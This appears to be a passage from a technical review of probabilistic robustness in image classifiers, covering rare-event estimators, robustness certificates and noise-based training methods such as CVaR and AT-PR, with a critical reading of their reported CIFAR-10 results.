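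If a network errs on a fraction p of perturbations, the probability that it makes no errors in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no errors in n draws can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Showing that one image has a failure probability below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without an error, and doing this for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 30 billion. Showing that the average failure probability over images is below one in a million takes only about three million error-free runs in total, if each run uses a random image and fresh noise. Quantile accuracy, however, depends on the failure probability p(x) of each image.

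Measuring a small p takes even more draws than ruling it out. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the relative error of a single draw as √((1 − p)/p), so the number of draws needed grows like 1/p. Getting the standard error down to 10% of p takes about 100/p draws, or 100 million when p is one in a million.

Small samples give unreliable results even at mild tolerances. An image with p = 0.02 should fail at a tolerance of 0.01, but with 100 draws per image, the number Robey and colleagues used, it has a 40% chance of producing at most one error and passing.

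### Reaching a rare error in stages

Multi-level splitting breaks one rare event into several common ones. Webb and colleagues give each perturbed image a score s, the network's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right one. The network errs when s reaches zero. In their main experiment, the procedure was as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the input and compute s for each.
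2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of copies reach, and discard the rest.
3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are 10,000 copies again. Then try 1,000 small random steps on each copy, rejecting any step that leaves the perturbation set or takes the score below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero.

The random steps turn the duplicates into fresh samples of the noise above the threshold. If the thresholds are L₁, L₂ and so on, up to zero, then

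p = P[s ≥ L₁] × P[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] × … × P[s ≥ 0 given the last threshold]

Every factor is about 0.1 except the last, which may be larger. Estimating a probability of one in a million therefore takes about six rounds, and one in a billion takes about nine.

With these settings, each round takes about ten million runs of the network. For a failure probability of one in a million, splitting takes 60 million runs in total, not much less than the 100 million that plain sampling needs for a 10% standard error. For one in a billion, splitting takes 90 million runs and plain sampling needs 100 billion. Even if all the rounds were independent, splitting would have a standard error of 7% in the first case and 9% in the second, so the comparison is roughly fair.

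Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate exactly 172 of 500 safety properties. Splitting found a violation of each. Plain sampling missed the eight rarest despite using ten billion draws, and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting.

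The method also works on larger networks, but slowly. For one CIFAR-100 image and a network with about two million parameters, an estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with plain sampling where that was feasible. At ten minutes each, 10,000 images would take 69 days on the same hardware.

If an image has no errors, the thresholds keep rising indefinitely. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen floor and report zero. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the floor was about 3 × 10^−109. They also used the method to track a network during training meant to make it provably robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Robustness to changes of up to 0.2 improved, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

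A positive estimate always comes with actual errors that anyone can check. An estimate of zero is weaker evidence because the copies find errors by moving towards higher scores, so they can miss a small pocket of errors if the scores around it don't rise towards it. The random steps also have to mix the copies thoroughly, and CIFAR-10 images needed more steps than the smaller digit images for the same accuracy.

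### Later estimators

In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) turned the estimate into a hypothesis test of whether p lies below a critical level. Zhao classes their method as a variant of splitting known as "last particle". It replaces only the lowest-scoring copy at each step instead of discarding 90% at once. With N copies and perfect mixing, the number of replacements before all the copies are errors follows a Poisson distribution with mean N · ln(1/p) for any network. This makes exact guarantees possible with a finite number of copies. For N = 100 and p = one in a million, the mean is about 1,380 with a standard deviation of 37, which determines p to within a factor of about 1.4. That is often precise enough to decide whether p is below the critical level.

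These methods use only the network's outputs. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) also uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which the score rises, to guide the copies' steps.

Importance sampling moves the centre of the noise to the nearest error and weights each draw to correct for the move. If the boundary is flat and the noise is Gaussian, with a failure rate of one in a million, half the draws after the move are errors, and a relative standard error of 10% takes about 540 draws instead of 100 million. But if errors also lie in another direction, a draw that lands there has an enormous weight and makes the estimate unreliable. Bai and colleagues therefore use mixed integer programming, an exact but computationally demanding kind of optimization, to search for every centre needed. Their method covers Gaussian noise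 and networks built from linear pieces. *Over-Conservativeness* found the number of centres to be "huge" even for a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons.

The experiment in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) used Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.2 to 0.3.

### Path sampling for the intermediate-q loss

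The intermediate-q loss has the same problem, because at high q it depends almost entirely on large losses that random draws seldom include. The ship photograph has ten errors among 1,000 perturbations, and its true value at q = 10 is 3.2. Fifty random draws include none of these errors 61% of the time, and the estimate is then about 0.8.

Rice and colleagues instead draw from a series of distributions that increasingly favour high losses. For each t between 0 and q, they multiply the probability of every perturbation by L^t and rescale. At t = 0 this is the original noise. By t = 2, the ship's errors make up 72% of draws instead of 1%. Writing E_t for the expected value under the distribution with exponent t, the derivative of ln E[L^t] with respect to t is E_t[ln L]. Integrating from 0 to q and dividing by q gives

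ln ‖L‖_q = (1/q) · ∫ from 0 to q of E_t[ln L] dt

The logarithm of the intermediate-q loss is thus the average log-loss along the path from t = 0 to t = q. To estimate it, Rice and colleagues raise t in equal steps, draw one perturbation at each step, starting from the previous one, and take the geometric mean of the losses. For pixel changes they use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the perturbation a random push, uses the gradient of the log-loss to steer it for several steps, and bounces it off the limits of the perturbation set. An accept-or-reject rule then corrects for the finite step size.

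They tested three CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 0.03. Path sampling used 50 draws with ten gradient steps each, plain sampling used 500 draws, and the attack used 50 PGD steps from each of ten starting points. The table shows the average loss.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD | Plain sampling, q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 | 1.216 |
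| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 | 0.756 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 | 0.761 |

The standard network has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at q = 1 and a higher loss at q = 10. The network trained on random noise still has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at q = 10, but a higher loss at q = 100. Which network is more robust therefore depends on q, and the table does not show which q matches failures in use.

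The choice of estimator can also reverse the ranking. At q = 1,000, plain sampling ranks the noise-trained network slightly ahead of the adversarially trained one, while path sampling estimates its loss at almost four times that of the adversarially trained network. At such a high q, plain sampling practically returns the largest loss among the 500 draws. For the standard network, even the path sampling estimate at q = 1,000 is far below the loss under attack.

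Rice and colleagues treat the higher of two estimates as the more accurate. Plain sampling underestimates on average, but path sampling can underestimate too. For an adversarially trained digit classifier at q = 10, path sampling gave 0.048 and plain sampling gave 0.051, so the path estimate was almost certainly too low. A short chain may end before it reaches the regions of high loss.

Plain sampling does much better when the perturbations have few dimensions. Rice and colleagues also tested flips, rotations, rescaling and crops of images. For these, they used a random walk instead of gradient steps. For the standard network at q = 1,000, plain sampling gave 3.865, path sampling gave 4.889, and the highest loss seen during the walk averaged 5.625. Plain sampling reached 69% of the highest loss found, compared with 7% for pixel noise.

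### Proving a bound

Because an estimate can miss errors, some methods instead compute a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on their probability. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) starts from worst-case verification methods, which find a linear function that never exceeds the network's margin between the right class and a rival within the perturbation set. Let μ be the value of this function on the undisturbed image and A its list of coefficients. If every input value can change by up to ε, the worst perturbation lowers the function by ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The image is safe from that rival if μ is larger than ε‖A‖₁.

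Random changes partly cancel. For independent, symmetric noise within the same limits, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P[margin ≤ 0] ≤ exp( −μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²) )

where ‖A‖₂ is the Euclidean length of A. If all 3,072 coefficients had the same size and the linear function stayed fixed, accepting a failure probability of 0.01% would allow a radius 13 times as large as the worst case does.

The actual gains were much smaller. For digit classifiers, the certified radius grew by 76.1% with two layers and 33.9% with four. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it grew by 10.6%, from 0.00189 to 0.00209, or about half a step on the scale from 0 to 255. Requiring only 5% of perturbations to be safe, instead of 99.99%, raised the radius only to 0.00210. The linear function therefore limits the radius. It has to stay below the true margin throughout the perturbation set, so it becomes looser as the set grows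 and the network gets deeper.

PROVEN also requires assumptions about the noise, such as the independence of its components. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) assumes only the noise's mean and covariance and bounds the CVaR over every distribution that has them. This makes the method conservative. For n-dimensional noise, the ellipsoid it certifies at tail share ε extends √(1/ε) times as far as typical Gaussian noise. That is 4.5 times as far for the worst 5%, but 1,000 times as far for the worst millionth, which would be well outside the range of possible images.

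Kishida tested the method on a digit classifier with 32 hidden neurons and 8-by-8-pixel inputs, using the mean and covariance of images of the digit 6 and defining the tail as the worst 20% of cases. The average margin in that tail was positive for samples from five of six distributions. It was −0.092 for Student's t-distribution, which produces more extreme values, even though the network correctly classified 94.3% of the samples from that distribution. The certificate is meant to cover this distribution too. The average may be negative because the certificate's condition compares the 6 with each rival digit separately, while the measured margin always compares it with the strongest rival.

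### Measuring how hard errors are to find

Olivier and Raj use an attack to learn how common adversarial perturbations are. To compute their measure, adversarial sparsity, they restrict the attack to a small part of the perturbation set and enlarge that part until the attack succeeds. For Euclidean perturbations of length 0.5, they pick a random direction and use binary search to find the smallest angle from it at which PGD finds an error. They average this angle over 100 directions. A larger angle means errors are harder to find.

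One test, for pixel changes of at most 8/255, starts from random noise that moves every colour value by the full amount, up or down. The attack then takes control of more and more of the values, in random order. It had to control an average of 57 of the 3,072 values (under 2%) before an ordinary ResNet-18 failed. After PGD adversarial training, that average rose to 277.

If errors were scattered evenly over all such noise patterns, these counts would correspond to failure probabilities of about 2^−57 and 2^−277, or 10^−17 and 10^−83, but real errors are not evenly scattered. Olivier and Raj describe a network that errs whenever one particular pixel value goes up. It fails on half of all random noise. In those cases the attack doesn't need to control any values, and in the other half it must keep adding values until it controls that one. The average is about 768 values, so by this measure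 the network looks far more robust than the adversarially trained one. Sparsity describes how errors are spread over the perturbation set and can't replace an estimate of p.

This measure does show differences that adversarial accuracy does not show. Olivier and Raj tested several old defences with 0% adversarial accuracy. JPEG compression raised the count from 57 to 81 and spatial smoothing to 78, so both removed some pixel perturbations, but neither increased the angle for Euclidean perturbations. Among ordinarily trained networks, one trained on images patched together from random crops reached 105.

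Comparisons between strong defences are less reliable, because the measure covers only images that the attack can break. One model with 65.83% adversarial accuracy had a count of 202, lower than the 277 of a ResNet-18 with 47.19% adversarial accuracy. Olivier and Raj suggest that the attack no longer broke the stronger model on the images with the fewest errors around them, so the count included only the more vulnerable images.

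### When nobody knows the noise

If the boundary is flat and the noise is Gaussian, noise 10% stronger than assumed raises a failure rate of one in a million to about eight in a million. The estimator in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* therefore searches for an unfavourable noise distribution instead of assuming one.

The estimator draws noise from a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. A small network sets their weights, centres and spreads. To keep the problem manageable, the estimator draws a small noise pattern, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and squeezes it into the permitted range. Training the network takes 50 passes through the data and reduces the margin between the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class, while the classifier stays fixed. The estimator then applies noise from the trained distribution to test images and counts the classifier's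 correct answers.

The method assumes smooth noise patterns, a modest number of Gaussian components and a known limit on the size of the changes. The table gives the percentage accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images it classifies correctly without noise. The learned distributions have seven components.

| Perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
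| Learned, same for all images | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned, depends on class | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
| Learned, depends on image | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| PGD | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

At 8/255, the failure rate is 0.70% under uniform noise and 13.49% under the worst learned noise, about 19 times as high. The difference persists after adversarial training. Slides for *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* report that a ResNet-18 had a failure rate of 0.22% under Gaussian noise and 4.41% under learned noise.

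The table also shows how far above the true minimum score the search can end. Noise that is the same for all images is a special case of image-dependent noise, so the true minimum for image-dependent noise must be at least as low. At 16/255, however, the search found a score of 84.17% with image-dependent noise and 73.25% with the same noise for all images, so the image-dependent search missed the true minimum by at least 10.9 points.

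The result also depends on which network supplies the image features. For the same ResNet-18 classifier, the score was 76.27% with features from ResNet-18 and 86.41% with features from ResNet-50. This weakens the earlier finding that ResNet-50 withstands learned noise best. Its lead over ResNet-18 was 10.5 points when each network used its own features, but 0.4 to 4.1 points when both used features from the same network.

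The slides describe the estimator as much faster than AutoAttack, taking 4 seconds rather than 30 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The 4 seconds exclude training, which takes 69 seconds per pass, or nearly an hour for 50 passes. Because the last step is plain sampling, the estimator also has the same limit of about 3/n as any other random test. It can find noise that makes a network fail several percent of the time, but it cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in a million.

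## Training on the tail of the perturbation distribution

A training method has to estimate the tail for every photograph in every batch while the weights keep changing, whereas a tester estimates it only once, after training. The training method can therefore use only a few perturbations for each estimate. Some methods draw them at random and give more weight to those with high losses, while others use gradients to search for high losses.

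The update to the network is a weighted average of gradients, one for each perturbation. Corruption training weights all perturbations equally, and CVaR training uses only those in the tail. The tilted loss weights each perturbation in proportion to e^(tL), and the intermediate-q loss in proportion to L^(q−1). PGD adversarial training puts all the weight on one perturbation. In the ship photograph example, 10 of the 1,000 perturbations cause errors. These ten get 1% of the weight in corruption training, 20% in CVaR training at ρ = 0.05 and 54% with the tilted loss at t = 1.

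### Averaging over noise

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* explains why corruption training needs only one random perturbation per image. One draw gives a poor estimate of the average loss on a single image, but the estimate is unbiased, so the errors largely cancel over a big dataset. Images on which the network often fails also dominate the dataset average, so it hardly matters that one draw usually misses the rare failures on other images.

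The table shows the paper's CIFAR-10 test accuracy for corruption training and seven-step PGD adversarial training, averaged over five runs. The larger noise has a radius of about 25/255.

| Training | Clean images | Noise, 8/255 | Larger noise | PGD attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Noise, 8/255 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Larger noise | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
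| PGD, 8/255 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

At each noise level, the network trained on that noise did best, about four points ahead of the adversarially trained one. PGD training also took about six times as long and generalized less well to new images. The adversarially trained network was 67.3% accurate under attack on its training images but only 40.1% on test images. For the network trained and tested on the smaller noise, the figures were 98.1% and 92.4%. This difference is consistent with the paper's theory, in which the bound on the gap between training and test loss under noise grows only with the logarithm of the width of the widest layer. For the adversarial loss, the corresponding measure of complexity grows at least with the square root of the number of input values.

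Training with noise can help even when the test images are clean. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the loss weighted mistakes on the digit 8 a hundred times as heavily as mistakes on other digits, and ordinary training quickly overfitted. A network trained with Gaussian noise had a lower test loss on noisy digits than the ordinary network had on clean ones.

### CVaR training

Robey and colleagues train on CVaR, using the formula with a minimum over a threshold α. Each photograph has its own threshold, and their algorithm does the following for every batch:

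1. Draw M noisy copies of each photograph and compute their losses.
2. Find the share s of copies whose loss is at least α, and change the threshold to α − η(1 − s/ρ), where η is a step size.
3. Repeat both steps T times with fresh noise.
4. Update the network's weights using only the copies with losses above α, and divide their summed gradients by ρM.

The threshold rises if more than a share ρ of the copies reach it and falls if fewer do. It therefore stays near the quantile u(ρ), and the network learns from the copies beyond it. Robey and colleagues used M = 20 and η = 1, and found that adjusting the threshold for more than about ten rounds made little difference.

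They compared this with other methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and uniform noise of radius 8/255. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | Noise | PGD attack | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | 86.35 | 79.17 |
| Random noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 | 86.35 | 79.19 |
| Tilted loss | 93.19 | 89.95 | 8.93 | 84.42 | 76.46 |
| Intermediate-q loss | 85.07 | 84.41 | 3.24 | 79.50 | 74.76 |
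| PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 83.18 | 82.32 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 0.71 | 91.45 | 88.55 |

CVaR training kept nearly all of the ordinary network's clean accuracy and had the highest quantile accuracy. Robey and colleagues say it led every other method by more than six points at ρ = 0.01. It led PGD training by 6.23 points, but DALE, an adversarial training method from an earlier paper by some of the same authors, reached 82.90%, which was only 5.65 points behind CVaR training.

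The CVaR network's advantage over the PGD network comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy. ProbAcc(0.01) is 5.27 points below clean accuracy for the CVaR network and 2.06 points below for the PGD network. The CVaR network's lead therefore shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter, from 8.27 points at ρ = 0.1 to 6.23 at ρ = 0.01. Under attack, the PGD network is 46 points ahead. The order must reverse at some smaller tolerance, though that tolerance may be far too small to check with 100 draws per image.

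On the other two datasets, CVaR training also had higher quantile accuracy than PGD training, but the size of the gap depended on the task. On SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, quantile accuracy at ρ = 0.01 was 91.74% for CVaR training, 89.42% for ordinary training and 83.82% for PGD training. On handwritten digits, it was 98.54% for CVaR training and 98.34% for PGD training, but accuracy under attack was 26.03% for CVaR training and 94.45% for PGD training. Robey and colleagues report no repeated runs for any of these results.

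### Was the network trained on a tail?

Robey and colleagues chose ρ by cross-validation from eight values: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. They found, "perhaps surprisingly", that larger values tended to give higher quantile accuracy, and suggested that training might be unstable when ρ was small.

The threshold rule shows why it could be. At ρ = 0.01 with 20 copies, a single copy above the threshold makes s/ρ equal to 5, so the threshold rises by 4. If no copy is above it, the threshold falls by 1. For the ship, the right threshold at this tolerance is 1. One error with a loss of 5 would raise the threshold from 1 to 5, and no copy could then exceed it until it fell again. Even with a perfect threshold, 20 draws include none of the worst 1% of perturbations 82% of the time. When they include one, the algorithm multiplies its gradient by 5.

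Curi and colleagues describe the same problem for CVaR over data points. Only a share ρ of a random batch contributes to the gradient, and the factor 1/ρ then inflates that gradient. They address this by sampling the hard examples more often as training goes on. That works for a fixed list of training images, but nobody can list all the perturbations of an image.

Half of the candidate values for ρ are 1 or more, and these don't define a tail. The share s cannot exceed 1, so 1 − s/ρ is never negative and the threshold can only fall. Once the threshold is below every loss, the algorithm weights all 20 noisy copies equally and minimizes their average loss, with gradients divided by ρ. Robey and colleagues don't report which value cross-validation selected for each dataset. If it was 1 or more, the "CVaR" network in the table was trained on this average loss.

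Corruption training should then have done almost as well, since it has the same objective and differs only in using fewer copies. But in the table it is no better than ordinary training, even on the noise it was trained on (91.15% against 91.31%). In the five-run comparison above, training on noise of the same radius raised accuracy on noisy images by three points, so the corruption training in Robey and colleagues' comparison looks unusually weak. Their results show that the algorithm produces a network that handles random noise well, but not that the emphasis on the tail is the reason.

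### How much of the range twenty draws can cover

Robey and colleagues present the algorithm as covering the full range between the average and the worst case, as CVaR does in theory. When they trained networks at a series of tolerances ρ, lower values gave higher accuracy under PGD and lower clean accuracy. The 0.71% accuracy under PGD in the table comes from a network whose ρ they chose for quantile accuracy, and a smaller ρ would have raised it.

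With 20 draws, though, the algorithm can't get near the worst case. At any tolerance of 5% or less, the exact CVaR of 20 equally likely losses is the highest of them, so CVaR training means training on the worst of 20 random draws. For a flat boundary and noise of radius 8/255, the worst of 20 draws moves an image about 0.034 towards the boundary, while an attack of the same radius moves it about 41 times as far.

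The rise in accuracy under PGD could also overstate the gain in robustness, because PGD can fail to find adversarial examples when gradients become very small. In *PRBench*, a CVaR-trained network was 33.45% accurate under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under AutoAttack.

The method also requires a lot of computation at these settings, because ten rounds with 20 copies require 200 evaluations of every photograph before the network's weights change. Robey and colleagues describe it as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in *PRBench*, a pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 61 seconds with CVaR training and 30 seconds with PGD.

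### Exponentials and powers

The tilted loss needs no threshold, because every perturbation contributes and the weights e^(tL) vary smoothly. But these weights grow so fast that the gradients become unstable at large t. Robey and colleagues tried values of t from 0.1 to 50. Their best tilted-loss network had slightly lower quantile accuracy than an ordinarily trained network at every tolerance, but withstood PGD on 8.93% of images. They were testing the tilted loss as a competitor to their own method, and may have tuned it less.

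*PRASS*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, replaces CVaR with entropic value at risk but still estimates it from random samples. Setting t according to a tail share ρ doesn't add high losses to the sample. If ρ is below 1/M, the best t for M draws is infinite, and the estimate is again the highest loss in the sample. *PRBench* treats the method as a variant of CVaR training and gives no separate results for it.

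To get around this limit, Rice and colleagues train on the intermediate-q loss using the same gradient-guided path sampling as in their tests, lowering the geometric mean of the sampled losses. The compute required grows with the number of samples, m, times the number of gradient steps per sample. For handwritten digits, they had enough compute for 25 samples with two steps each, and they compared this with 50 plain random draws. The table shows the test loss for pixel changes of up to 0.3, estimated by path sampling except in the last column.

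| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.043 | 0.160 | 1.420 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
| Plain draws, q = 10 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.412 | 1.336 | 3.722 |
| Plain draws, q = 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.390 | 1.268 | 3.488 |
| Path sampling, q = 10 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.467 | 1.307 | 5.012 |
| Path sampling, q = 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.684 | 1.646 |
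| PGD | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.270 |

Raising q from 10 to 1,000 cut the loss under PGD by two thirds with path sampling but changed almost nothing with plain draws, presumably because the highest of the 50 losses already dominated at q = 10. At q = 10, however, plain draws gave the better network, so path sampling helps only when q is large.

The q used to train a network poorly predicted the q at which it would do best. The network trained with path sampling at q = 1,000 had the lowest loss in the table at q = 1 and q = 10, but at q = 1,000 its loss was more than three times that of the PGD network. Ordinary adversarial training was the better choice for achieving a low intermediate-q loss at q = 100 or above.

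Rice and colleagues also tried the method on CIFAR-10 but found it computationally difficult to use enough samples, and they leave open how best to estimate the loss during training. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the method had the lowest quantile accuracy in their table and almost no resistance to attack. Its clean accuracy was about as low as PGD training's.

### Training on the widest region of errors

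Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, keep the attack from adversarial training but change which of its results the network learns from. Standard adversarial training uses the perturbation with the highest loss it can find, even if that lies in a tiny pocket of errors that random noise would practically never hit. Their method, AT-PR, instead uses the perturbation inside the widest region of errors:

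1. Run PGD ten times from random starting points, with varying step sizes and numbers of steps, to collect different adversarial examples.
2. From each of them, search for the nearest point at which the network's answer becomes correct again. The distance to this point is the radius of the largest ball around the example that contains only errors.
3. Train on the example with the largest radius.

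Correcting the widest region is meant to remove the largest share of the errors. In 3,072 dimensions, the balls themselves cannot contain that share, because balls smaller than the perturbation set fill almost none of its volume, and almost all the errors that noise hits lie outside them. The radius may still be a useful guide. If the boundaries are flat and have similar orientations, an attack gets furthest past the boundary closest to the photograph, and random noise also crosses that boundary most often.

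Zhang, Chen and colleagues report, from experiments with 38 models, that AT-PR improves probabilistic robustness more than standard adversarial training does, with a smaller loss in generalization. *PRBench*, which shares several authors with AT-PR, gives figures for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The third and fourth columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under noise, radius 0.03 | ProbAcc(0.01) | AutoAttack | Seconds per pass |
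|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 98.01% | 46.34% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 98.24% | 44.01% | 160 |

Probabilistic robustness is 0.05 points higher with AT-PR on one measure and 0.23 points higher on the other. Clean accuracy improves more, by 2.5 points, but AutoAttack accuracy is 2.3 points lower and training takes more than five times as long.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

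The most recent method begins with a proof. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. In the notation used so far, it is equivalent to

p(x) ≤ E[L] / ℓ_min

where ℓ_min is the smallest loss at which the network can make an error. This is Markov's inequality: if every error costs at least ℓ_min, errors can't be frequent when the average loss is low. With cross-entropy, an error means that the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so ℓ_min is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. For the ship, whose mean loss is 0.23, this guarantees a failure probability of at most 33%. The true value is 1%.

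Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir write the bound in terms of two probability distributions. One describes the noise around a photograph. The other, the "victim" distribution, gives every possible image a density proportional to e^(cL), which is higher for images that the network gets wrong. They interpret training as pushing the two distributions apart, so that fewer images are both close to the photograph and misclassified.

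To find such images, they draw from the product of the two distributions. They use Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that combines gradient steps with random noise. Starting from a completely random image, it takes 100 steps that lower

0.3 · ‖δ‖² − 0.42 · L

where ‖δ‖ is the distance from the photograph. Each step also adds a little random noise. The second term raises the loss and the first keeps the image near the original, without any fixed limit on the size of the change. The network then trains on the resulting images, and each image in the batch gets a weight proportional to e^(−βL), which reduces the influence of those with extreme losses.

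With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave a probabilistic robustness of 80.62% at noise scale 0.2, compared with 77.03% for PGD training. At scale 0.1 the two methods were nearly the same, at 95.53% and 95.26%. Clean accuracy was also similar, at 82.44% and 82.00%, but accuracy under a PGD attack of radius 8/255 was only 32.53%, compared with 45.80% for PGD training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir say the weights improve robustness to noise by stopping the network from concentrating on extreme worst cases.

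### Do the weights explain the result?

The quantity that Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir maximize is equivalent to the existing objective of corruption training. Written out in full, it is −c · E[L] plus a constant, because the terms that depend on the victim distribution's normalization cancel, so maximizing it minimizes the average loss under noise. Their convergence theorem confirms this. If the method drew many perturbations of each photograph and set β equal to c, the weights would exactly undo the preference for high losses, and the gradient would converge to that of the plain noise average, so a perfect implementation would amount to corruption training with much more computation.

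The implementation instead draws only one perturbation per photograph and compares weights across the 256 photographs in a batch. With β = c = 0.42, this would reduce the weights of the hardest photographs to almost nothing, so Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir set β to 0.001. At that value, a photograph with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of a photograph with a loss of 0. An appendix shows that, with perfect sampling and large batches, the method then follows the gradient of a tilted loss with t = c − β = 0.419, apart from a slight change in how much each photograph counts. Without any weights, t would be 0.42.

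The sampling isn't close to perfect either. To sample from the stated distribution with a step size of 0.3, Langevin dynamics would have to add noise with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.3), or about 0.77, to every colour value at every step. The experiments used 0.001. With so little noise, the procedure is practically an ordinary gradient attack with a penalty on distance, and it settles where the perturbation is about 0.7 times the gradient of the loss. Sampling correctly would not have helped, because the noise distribution in the theory has a standard deviation of 1.29 per colour value at these settings. Colour values range only from 0 to 1, so this is close to drawing images at random. The bound therefore doesn't describe the noise used in the tests, which had scales from 0.1 to 0.2.

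Nearly equal weights should have almost no effect. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained networks with and without these weights. The table shows the networks' probabilistic robustness at scale 0.2.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | New method without weights | New method with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.03% | 79.81% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-50 | 79.98% | 79.25% | 82.19% |
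| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.90% | 59.83% | 59.78% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-50 | 58.99% | 63.98% | 67.12% |

The weights appear to add about three points for the larger network and between zero and one point for the smaller one. When Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir added the weights to PGD training, the effect ranged from −1.1 to +3.2 points. When they added them to training with FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.00% to 42.63% for the larger network but stayed near zero for the smaller one. Differences of about 1% in the weights seem unlikely to have caused this. Chance is a more likely explanation, because FGSM training is known to collapse in some runs and not in others.

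The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, so we can't tell how much of any difference is due to chance. If the swings of up to three points are mostly chance, the new method's lead over the best competing method is uncertain too. At scale 0.2, that lead is 0.26, 0.61, 1.85 and 3.54 points in the four settings. A comparison with *PRBench* gives another reason for doubt. In *PRBench*, AT-PR had a clean accuracy 2.5 points above that of PGD training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but in this paper it is 1.7 points below.

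The unweighted method's 13-point gain over PGD training on CIFAR-100 with the smaller network is too large to dismiss in this way. The size of the training perturbations could explain it. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained the PGD networks with perturbations of at most 8/255, or 0.03, and tested them on noise three to six times as large. Their method has no such limit and may have trained on larger perturbations. An adversarially trained network with a higher limit would have been a fairer comparison.

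Their comparison also omits corruption training, even though it follows directly from their bound. In the five-run experiment in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, a network trained on the larger noise (radius about 0.1) classified 89.9% of noisy images correctly, 3.8 points more than the PGD network. Corruption training needs only one random draw per image, while the new method needs 100 gradient steps. With the new method, a pass through the CIFAR-10 training data takes about seven minutes, so a full training run of 100 passes takes nearly 12 hours.

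## Whether ordinary adversarial training already gives probabilistic robustness

Adversarial training ignores how common an error is, but it still removes many of the errors that random noise would cause. In *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this side effect with PRBench, a benchmark of 222 trained models that covers 13 training methods, seven datasets and ten architectures, from a four-layer network to large vision transformers. They conclude that adversarial training gives probabilistic robustness "for free", whereas training on random noise gives almost no adversarial robustness.

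This conclusion depends heavily on which images the score covers. Zhang and colleagues leave out every image that a network misclassifies without noise. If those images count as failures, training on uniform noise beats PGD training when the noise is weak, and on some datasets at every noise level they tested.

### The published scores

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random perturbations of each test image. For the colour datasets, they trained with perturbations of at most 8/255 (about 0.03) and tested with uniform noise of radius 0.03, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12. The largest test radius is almost four times the largest training perturbation.

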